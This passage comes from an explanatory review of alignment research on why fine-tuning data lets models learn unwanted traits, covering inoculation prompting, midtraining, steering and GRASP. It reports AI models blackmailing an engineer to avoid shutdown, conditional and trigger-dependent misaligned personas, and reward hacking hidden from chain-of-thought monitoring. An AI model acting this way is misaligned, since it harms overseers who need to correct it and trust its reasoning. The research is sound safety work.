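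On the GCD conversations, most training instructions to treat the user's answer as correct made the model confirm fewer wrong answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy on GCD problems. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Adding a warning at test time that the user might be wrong, without changing the training, barely helped.

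Wichers's team also tried instructions to praise the user. These reduced praise in the model's later answers, but with most of them the model still agreed with wrong answers as often as before, or more often. Every training reply contains both praise and agreement, and the instructions accounted only for the praise. This result counts somewhat against the idea that praise makes the model adopt the character of a flatterer, because a model that had not learned to praise users should then have agreed less.

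### Why the prompts work, and where the explanation falls short

Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. As in gradient starvation, training pushes only weakly towards an output that is already probable. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.1 to 0.9, the push towards Spanish falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the push towards capitals stays strong.

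Wichers and colleagues put this into a formula:

change in the trait without the prompt = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt already elicits).

The factor k measures how much of the change from training carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. In a toy experiment, k was usually close to 1. Suppose k is 1, the training answers are always in Spanish, and the model never uses Spanish without the instruction before training. If the instruction already makes the model use Spanish 90% of the time, training can add only 10 percentage points, so the trained model should use Spanish 10% of the time without the instruction. If the instruction makes it use Spanish only 30% of the time, the trained model should use Spanish 70% of the time without it.

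The formula also predicts that a training instruction can suppress a trait the developer wants. In one toy dataset, the answers were both playful and empathetic, and the developer wanted only the empathy. Asking the original model for playful answers also made it more empathetic, so training with that instruction suppressed the learning of both traits.

Some evidence supports this mechanism directly. Tan's team first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish, although it doesn't mention a language. A similar test with an assistant called Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect. In Wichers's experiments, prompts that elicited a behaviour more strongly before training also tended to suppress it more afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings.

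The prediction failed in a fifth setting, where none of the prompts made the base model Qwen 2 exploit the visible tests before training, but the prompts still reduced that behaviour after training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that prompts meant to elicit bad advice and broad misalignment often did not do so before training, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests.

Qwen 2 may have learned during training to exploit the tests whenever the instruction was present. That would also lower the rate of exploitation on ordinary prompts, by making the behaviour depend on the instruction. The instruction's content must still matter, since Tan's irrelevant placebo prompts didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

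### When the trait attaches to the prompt

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for behaviour that ordinary tests miss because it depends on a cue from training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When tested with the formatting instruction that had accompanied the 90 answers, the model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

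Ten models were then trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of them, the persona appeared at most 1% of the time without that prompt. With the prompt, it appeared close to 100% of the time. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also bring the persona back, despite its opposite meaning. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the persona up to 90% of the time in others that differed only in their random seed. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The wording of the inoculation prompt therefore affects how reliably it suppresses the persona and how easily other prompts bring it back.

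Dubiński's team also returned to Betley's educational control and tested whether the models had learned to misbehave only when a request resembled those in training. The results partly supported this for GPT-4.1, which gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions but gave them 7.1% of the time when questions had a similar educational framing. For GPT-4o, the rate with that framing was only 0.3%.

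Ordinary good data can hide a behaviour in the same way. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip. When 20% of a dataset was insecure code and the rest was helpful chat, GPT-4o passed the usual test but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when it had to answer inside a code template. The helpful examples differ from the harmful ones in subject and format as well as conduct, so the rule "misbehave when the prompt looks like code" fits the whole mixture.

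Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on marked examples, both alone and mixed with clean ones. The marked examples were answers that exploit a grading rule, each with an inoculation prompt. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. Under the inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training, 6.7% after training only on marked examples, and 15.7% after training on a mix that was 80% clean. The model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time under the ordinary prompt, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have found nothing unusual. The rate was 9.5% under a prompt that the model had never seen but that loosely resembled the inoculation prompt.

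These percentages come from each run's worst point in training, which inflates them slightly, but the comparison is fair because the team treated all the runs alike. The result is awkward for developers because they would naturally add an inoculation prompt only to the examples that need it, so the prompt appears on all the bad examples and none of the good ones.

Training with an invented token doesn't necessarily stop related prompts from bringing a behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a newly learned token in place of an ordinary instruction. The misalignment score was 0.21 with the default prompt and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, a word related to the token's meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt's similarity to the training prompts in the fine-tuned model's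 internal representations was a better predictor of whether it brings a behaviour back than its wording or meaning. This might explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger, but the finding is a correlation from two behaviours in one family of models.

Training a model on its own answers weakens the association between the training prompt and misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. Under the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1%. The reasoning may work as a longer inoculation prompt,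 because it includes an innocent explanation for each wrong answer.

### Varying the prompts on clean examples

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, combine inoculation with contrast examples. They assume that most training examples show a wanted and an unwanted trait together and that only 5% show the wanted trait alone. Their method, stratified inoculation, has three steps:

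1. Add the inoculation prompt to every example that isn't clearly clean.
2. Give the clean examples many different prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, including ordinary instructions, unrelated sentences and direct negations of the inoculation prompt.
3. Repeat the clean examples until they make up 25% of the training.

The second step shows the model that the unwanted trait should be absent under a wide range of prompts, including ones that resemble the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz's team tested the method on six pairs of traits, such as writing in French and writing in capitals, or using technical vocabulary and giving harmful financial advice, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. When prompts didn't ask for the unwanted trait, it appeared less often in every case than after ordinary inoculation. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average, and broad misalignment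 was lower in the three set-ups with harmful advice.

Repeating the clean examples accounts for part of the gain. When the team repeated them equally often but gave every example the inoculation prompt, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with varied prompts. The clean examples also had to show the wanted trait. In the French experiment, clean answers that were neither in French nor in capitals kept the model from writing in capitals, but it hardly learned to write in French.

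Sorting a bad example in with the clean ones trains the model on the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, and the trait spreads, but giving a clean example the inoculation prompt does little harm. It is therefore safer for a developer to count an example as clean only when fairly sure of it. The team introduced these sorting mistakes at random, though, and a real classifier might keep missing the same subtle kind of flattery.

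Stratified inoculation doesn't stop a model from showing the unwanted trait when the inoculation prompt is present. The regression suggests that this is because clean examples without the prompt leave the prompt as the best explanation for the trait, just as clean number lists did for the name Michael. Clean answers with the prompt are evidence against that explanation. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones, the trait under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

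### Why examples can't be judged one at a time

A developer might check a doubtful batch of data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone. A model trained only on the 5,000 marked number lists doesn't answer in German, and neither does one trained only on clean lists, so both batches would pass. Reading the lists wouldn't help, because they contain only numbers. The model answers in German only when it has been trained on both batches and someone then mentions Michael.

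What a training example teaches depends on the rest of the dataset, and this can also work in a developer's favour. On its own, a conversation in which the assistant confirms a user's correct greatest common divisor fits both agreeing with the user and being correct. If the dataset also contains conversations in which the assistant corrects users who are wrong, the same example helps teach the model when to confirm an answer. A developer therefore can't judge whether the conversation is a good training example without knowing what else the model will be trained on.

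Testing every combination of batches isn't practical, since even ten batches can be combined in 1,023 ways. Developers can test the final mixture, but they need to guess which cues to put in the test prompts, and the sources of the data are a reasonable place to start. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unnoticed fault. The faulty model's subject could act as the marker and the other models' outputs as the clean data, so the fault would appear only when users asked about that subject. Clarke's team suggest that, before mixing the data, developers remove templates and tags that reveal where an example came from. They haven't tested this, and it wouldn't help when the marker is the subject.

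## Changing the starting model or the weight updates

Developers who can't improve the examples can change another part of training. Examples that fit two solutions equally well don't change the prior odds between them, so developers can try to shift those odds before fine-tuning starts. They can also interfere with the weight updates to make the unwanted solution harder to reach.

### Describing the principles first

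Alignment midtraining trains a pretrained model on many documents about how an AI should or does behave, before the model learns to hold conversations. The documents look like ordinary text, such as manuals, news articles and stories. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote theirs about a model that follows a written specification. According to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the aim was for later training on a single principle to generalise to the whole specification.

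Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the idea on a task with two possible motives. The model plays a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading runs in an invented seafaring world. It can choose the cheapest crew, which maximises profit, or follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the fewest runs and never mentions cost. One copy of GLM-4.5-Air trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Each copy trained on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words), counting four passes through the same documents. Both then went through the same instruction tuning and trained on the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which the cheapest crew was always the one the charter would pick.

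When the two rules led to different choices, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The demonstrations were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference.

Baines's team then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The 164 demonstrations are contrast examples, and a good learner should respond to them, although the team describes this result as brittleness. For the first model, "choose the cheapest crew" now fits every demonstration and "follow the charter" fits only 98%. If a learner assumes that one label in ten is a mistake, two such examples turn odds of 9 to 1 for the charter into 9 to 1 against it. The result is still bad news for developers,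 because 2% of a real dataset may well reward the wrong thing, and midtraining offers little protection against that.

Talking to the charter model wouldn't reveal the change, because it knew and endorsed the charter about as much after the 164 examples as without them. But it had started to abandon the charter more often as the charter's crew became more expensive.

Midtraining also helped only partly with rules that the demonstrations left out. In another experiment, the demonstrations clearly favoured the charter but used only five of its seven clauses. Midtraining on documents about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's rate from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without any worked cases.

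The training method also mattered. In a newer Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous task, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the charter model reasoned in writing, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options and sometimes quoted it, but still chose the cheapest crew. Most of these conditions had a single training run, so small differences between them may be noise.

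### Stories about well-behaved AI

The dispatcher documents describe the same task that the model later learns. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether general writing about AI has a similar effect. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option.

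| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios related to the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most because the team had written thousands of documents for each scenario in the middle column. After both models received the same supervised and preference fine-tuning and a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model whose pretraining included documents about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Training on the documents lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average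 of 2 to 4 percentage points. It also didn't prevent emergent misalignment when the models were later fine-tuned on narrow harmful data.

After fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model pretrained on ordinary text, which is not what we would expect if documents simply made the behaviour they describe more likely. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports something similar. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice's documents, then trained it to reason about maths and code, with no safety training. On Tice's own scenarios, documents about aligned AI still helped and documents about misaligned AI still hurt, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, both kinds of document led to similar scores, at least as good as those without any documents. On agentic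 tasks, neither kind made a clear difference. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making AI alignment more salient, however the AI in them behaved.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report better results at Anthropic with a different mix of documents. In a fictional test, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the researchers were trying to fix this. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and they concluded that a model given tools and a dramatic situation therefore fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI in stories. In a related test about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the persona selection model.

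Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AI characters, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov's team also ran reinforcement learning on models trained on the constitution documents and on one that wasn't. The models trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout, even when the conversational training between the document training and the reinforcement learning was the same.

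The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passes up an unethical way to reach its goal. The situations were very similar to those in the test, but misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the team generated the answers with an instruction to think about ethics, then removed the instruction before training, the rate fell to about 3%. In the first set, the assistant often ignored the unethical option without comment. Those answers fit "get on with the assigned work" as well as "refuse to do wrong", and the added reasoning makes the second explanation more likely. This method changes the examples rather than the starting model or the weight updates, but it suggests why documents that explain a principle can help where demonstrations alone don't.

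A developer who uses midtraining must be able to describe the intended principles, but doesn't need to know which unwanted solutions the demonstrations allow. Midtraining makes the unwanted solution less likely, but further training can still produce it. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, which is consistent with the effect that 164 contrary examples had on the dispatchers.

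### Removing or supplying a concept during training

If developers already know what they don't want a model to learn, they can act on it more directly. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which starts by finding a direction v in the model's activations that represents the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, it removes that direction from the activations h:

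h′ = h − (h · v)v, where v has length 1.

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The later layers no longer receive the concept, so training has to fit the examples without those layers relying on it.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare two versions of this method on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. The version that looked for directions with principal component analysis cut this to 0.5%, and the one that used a sparse autoencoder cut it to 2.4%. Both versions also weakened the skill being taught, represented here by writing vulnerable code. The share of coding tasks in which the model wrote such code fell from 93.9% to 84.8% with principal component analysis and 87.3% with the autoencoder. The wanted task may use the same concept as the unwanted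 behavior, and ablation removes that concept from both.

Preventative steering does the opposite and adds the unwanted trait to the activations during training:

h′ = h + εv.

Here v is the average activation on answers that show the trait minus the average on answers that show its opposite, and ε sets the strength. Developers remove the vector after training. This method resembles inoculation prompting but uses a vector instead of an instruction. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compares the two.

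Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on answers full of malicious advice, and a language model rated how evil the results were from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without a defense, 33.3 with steering, and 31.6 with inoculation prompts. On a milder dataset, steering lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3, and inoculation prompts lowered it to 2.0. Steering with random vectors of the same length barely helped, so the original vector doesn't work only by marking the training context.

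The protection also blocks some harmless learning. When every malicious answer was in capital letters, an undefended model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals, but a model steered at the same strength wrote only 50.8% that way. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the malicious behavior but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. Preference data in which the correct answer is always the longer one poses the same difficulty.

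A simplified calculation shows how adding a trait can prevent a model from learning it. Suppose the training answers show the trait at strength 1, the model itself supplies s, and the vector supplies ε. Training pushes s up or down in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − s − ε.

| Strength of the vector (ε) | First push on a model without the trait | Final s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
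| 2 | −1 | −1 |

With ε = 2, the vector overshoots the trait's strength in the training answers, so training teaches the model to counteract the vector. A model that already has the trait at strength 1 would also end at −1. An inoculation prompt seldom makes a model show a trait more strongly than the training answers do, so on this account it can stop training from strengthening the trait but can't make training weaken it.

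The measurements largely match. Grant's team calculated the direction in which training pushes the activations. Undefended training pushed them towards the trait, steering reversed the push, and inoculation prompts reduced it to nearly zero. In further training of an already malicious model, steering lowered its score by 61.0 points compared with undefended training, while the team's set of three inoculation prompts lowered it by 0.7. Single prompts worked somewhat better. Inoculation prompts also made the training answers easier to predict, whereas effective steering could make them harder to predict, as one would expect if the vector overshoots.

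The gradient component that affects the trait can be only part of the explanation. Forcing it to point towards or away from the trait changed how much of the trait the model learned. But when the team removed this component, steering still gave some protection and inoculation prompting worked as well as before.

### GRASP

Both of these methods need a name for the unwanted trait and examples of it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues developed GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns) for cases where the developer has neither. It is based on a causal account of ambiguous data, in which the curators' intent affects both the task in the examples and how the examples carry it out. On this account, the curators of the insecure-code data asked for flaws hidden as a malicious programmer would hide them, and this request produced both the flawed code and the malicious persona. The curators'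 intent is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together even though neither causes the other. In the educational control, the code was the same but the intent was different, and the broad misalignment didn't appear.

GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA, and save the resulting change to each weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in each change. This is a pair of directions, v in the matrix's input and u in its output, given by the top singular vectors.
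3. Discard the fine-tuned model and train again from the start. At every step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along this pattern, replacing g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

If u and v both point along the first coordinate, for example, the third stage sets the top-left entry of the gradient matrix to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. The main difference from concept ablation is that the model keeps whatever it already represents along u and v, though fine-tuning can't add to it. Training twice roughly doubles the computation.

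The method depends on the strongest pattern being the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee's team split each example's gradient into a persona part and a task part, and make three assumptions about them. The persona part has the same pattern in every example and differs only in strength. The task part is spread fairly evenly over many patterns, because a real task has many subtopics. And the persona part is much stronger than the task part, because the persona is what surprises the pretrained model. Let ᾱ be the average strength of the persona part, m the size of the average task part, and r the number of patterns the task is spread over. With unlimited examples, their identification theorem says that

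|u · u*| × |v · v*| ≥ 1 − 2m / (ᾱ√r),

where u* and v* are the true directions of the persona. A value of 1 means that GRASP has found them exactly. If the persona part is five times as strong as the task part and r is 16, the value is at least 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. If the two parts are equally strong and r is 4, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing. With a finite dataset there is also an error from noise, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. More examples don't shrink the term in the formula.

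A second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, the third stage removes nearly all of the persona part and at most on the order of 1/√r of the task part, or about a quarter when r is 16.

The third assumption limits where GRASP can help. Hidden malice is unlikely behaviour for a model that has had safety training, but agreeing with users isn't, since many models already do it. In the greatest common divisor data, the gradient towards agreement might therefore be weak, and the strongest pattern could be part of the arithmetic. The paper describes losing the guarantee when a correlation is natural to the model as an advantage, but a natural correlation can still be unwanted. It recommends inspecting the pattern before removing it, which requires some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

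They tested GRASP on three datasets for which they thought the assumptions plausible.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour: ordinary training | Unwanted behaviour: GRASP | Task score: ordinary training | Task score: GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial posts from Reddit, 70% right-leaning | 47.3% right-leaning answers on other politics | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

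The insecure-code result is the strongest, with less misalignment and a smaller loss in task performance than either version of concept ablation. In the medical test, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters gave about 4 misaligned answers, down from roughly 20. The task score in this test measures how closely the model follows the style of subtly bad advice it was trained on, so GRASP kept the narrow behaviour and reduced its spread.

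The political result is more mixed. Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. The original model scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice, well above every fine-tuned version. GRASP therefore reduced the harm from fine-tuning, but a developer who wanted good financial advice would have done better to skip the training.

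A model may still learn a trait through another pattern when one is blocked. Gilligan-Lee's team saw this when they used labelled examples to choose the direction to block. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.6% after one pass through the insecure code and 3.3% after two. With GRASP's own directions, the rate was still zero after three passes.

### Changing the loss

Developers can also change the loss that training minimises. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning on harmless data about school maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They tested ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO, along with two methods that change the prompts. These were inoculation prompting and conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control marker such as "safe" before each prompt. They also tested ORPO, which adds to the supervised loss a term that rewards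 a wider gap between the probabilities of a good answer and a bad one, and a method that adds a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each method, they measured how well the model did its task, how often jailbreaks succeeded, and how often the model endorsed traits such as narcissism.

The choice of loss made little difference to safety with up to 50,000 tokens of training data, but the methods' results diverged with more. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 800,000 tokens of maths with ORPO, 8.7% of attacks succeeded and the model solved 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, 9.3% of attacks succeeded and the model solved 73.5% of the problems. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting all increased endorsement of unpleasant traits at the largest dataset sizes, while ORPO and the KL penalty produced no significant increase.

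The paper concludes that the loss becomes a main influence on safety as training increases, but its averages support this only weakly. Across all amounts of maths data, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% with the KL penalty, which the paper calls protective. On legal questions, all six methods scored between 11.8% and 12.3%, with margins of error of nearly 2 points. The data also differed slightly between methods. ORPO and DPO added unsafe answers as examples of what to avoid, so their developers had to know in advance what an unsafe answer looks like. That extra information may explain part of ORPO's advantage, although DPO had it too and did no better than supervised fine-tuning on maths.

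None of the four datasets set two known rules against each other, so the comparison can't show which loss leads a model to the intended rule. A KL penalty alone is unlikely to determine which rule the model learns, because it compares the new model with the old one on the training prompts, where both rules give the same answers. When a user is wrong about a greatest common divisor, the penalty would mostly preserve the starting model's behavior, which helps only if that behavior was good.

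## Evidence from production models

People investigating a production model usually start with a behavior that users or staff have noticed, then look for what in training might have caused it. To confirm a suspected cause, they need to retrain the model with one part of the training changed, which is expensive.

### Traits that survive filtering

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and compared them with the finished models (*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, June 2026). The results were very similar on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a programming task that left room for cheating, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The team concludes that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, but doesn't claim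 this for other models. A company whose reinforcement learning did more to train these properties might get a different result.

If SFT teaches a trait, deleting the examples that show it ought to remove the trait. In practice this often works poorly, and Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) investigates why, using three traits of Gemini after SFT:

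- Negative emotion, when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong.
- Date confusion, when the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test asks it to summarise documents from that year.
- Blackmail, in a contrived scenario where the model acts as an agent.

The team took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that shows none of these traits after SFT. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts with the original answers, which two other open models had written. They then repeated the fine-tuning on the same prompts with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

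Blackmail and date confusion persisted when the student model was trained on Gemini's answers but not when it was trained on Olmo's. The student model and the prompts were the same in both cases, so the answers must have caused the difference. With the other teachers, too, the student tended to show more of a trait if its teacher did. Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Google's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher hardly affected it.

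The team had started with seven explanations for why filtering fails, and these results count against several of them.

| Explanation | Why filtering would fail | What the results indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak versions of the trait, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | The answers carry the trait even when their content is unrelated to it | Unlikely, because teacher and student started from different weights |
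| Persona from pretraining | The data identify the model as Gemini, a character it already knows | A simple version is unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining answers still suggest an assistant with the trait | Mild support |
| Underspecified prompts | The prompts leave the tested behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Doesn't explain the difference for blackmail or date confusion, but possible for negative emotion |
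| Bad prompts | Some prompts have odd effects even with perfect answers | Doesn't explain the difference for blackmail or date confusion |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would leave the trait in place | False for blackmail and date confusion |

### Replacing answers and dropping prompts

The team next looked for the answers that caused these traits. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. The student showed date confusion when it was trained on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the other 9,266, but not when the two sources were swapped. The same pattern held for blackmail with the 540 prompts where either answer involved role play. However, dropping either group of prompts from the training data had almost no effect on the corresponding trait.

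Replacing a bad answer removes it, as deletion does, but also shows the model what to do instead. Olmo's answers serve as contrast examples. Once the date prompts are deleted, "accept recent dates" and "doubt recent dates" can both fit the remaining data, and the student apparently learns to doubt them by extrapolating from Gemini's other answers. If Google counts doubting the date as a mistake, the original answers were misspecified, and filtering them left an underspecified dataset.

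This is compatible with the poor result for "underspecified prompts" in the table, because that explanation covers only cases where the model falls back on pretraining. Here the model seems to have relied on the rest of its fine-tuning data. The team can't yet tell whether the other answers in that data suggest a character who would doubt the date or contain milder examples of the same doubt.

Blackmail was less tied to one kind of prompt. Training on almost every group of Gemini answers the team tried raised the blackmail rate, including a group of 89 answers to prompts from a safety dataset where one of the two answers was a refusal. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles. Playing a role is fine when a user asks for it, so this data looks underspecified. It fits both "act a part on request" and "treat any dramatic situation as a part".

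Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity to blackmail, so its lack of blackmail may only reflect lower ability. Ability explains less of the difference between the Gemini students. The student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the others, but it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

These experiments show that a teacher's answers can pass on the traits. They don't identify the examples in Google's own SFT data that gave Gemini its traits, because the team used Olmo's prompts and new answers from a finished Gemini model. The team also guessed which groups of prompts to test, so other groups might matter as much.

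### A penalty applied to written reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also leave open which objective a model learns. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by reward hacking less or by mentioning it less in its reasoning.

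To compare these two solutions in a simplified example, suppose passing a test earns 1 point, a shortcut that the model mentions loses 0.5 points, and an honest attempt passes 60% of the time.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Take the shortcut and mention it | 0.5 |
| Take the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 |
| Attempt the task honestly | 0.6 |

On tasks where honest attempts always pass, they receive the same reward as unmentioned shortcuts, so the reward is underspecified. On tasks where honest attempts sometimes fail, unmentioned shortcuts receive more reward, so the reward is misspecified. A real training run probably includes both kinds of task.

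Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in hacking terms is therefore a poor measure of how many hacks the model stopped mentioning. The model may have used fewer of these terms per hack, or written less about shortcuts it considered but didn't take.

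A comparable run in which the reward didn't depend on the reasoning serves as an approximate control. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking. Google analysed an existing small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4.

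A KL penalty may also lead to hidden shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models trained with this penalty learned to hack while writing as if they were really solving the problem. This may be because ordinary-looking reasoning keeps the penalty low while the final answer earns the reward.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposure alone doesn't show that these models learned to hide anything, but without an unaffected run for comparison, a developer would struggle to tell whether a model that seldom mentions shortcuts has stopped taking them.

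### Goblins

The rewards that OpenAI used for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities affected its models' behavior well beyond that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch.

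The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games, so this figure alone doesn't show that training was the cause.

OpenAI then compared answers the model gave to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The comparison does not control for the rest of the answer, and an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again would show how much the word itself affects the score.

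OpenAI says it unknowingly gave especially high rewards to creature metaphors, so the reward was misspecified. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so whether the model should use these metaphors elsewhere was underspecified. The objectives "mention goblins when the prompt asks for a nerdy style" and "mention goblins" earn the same reward under that prompt. As training went on, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

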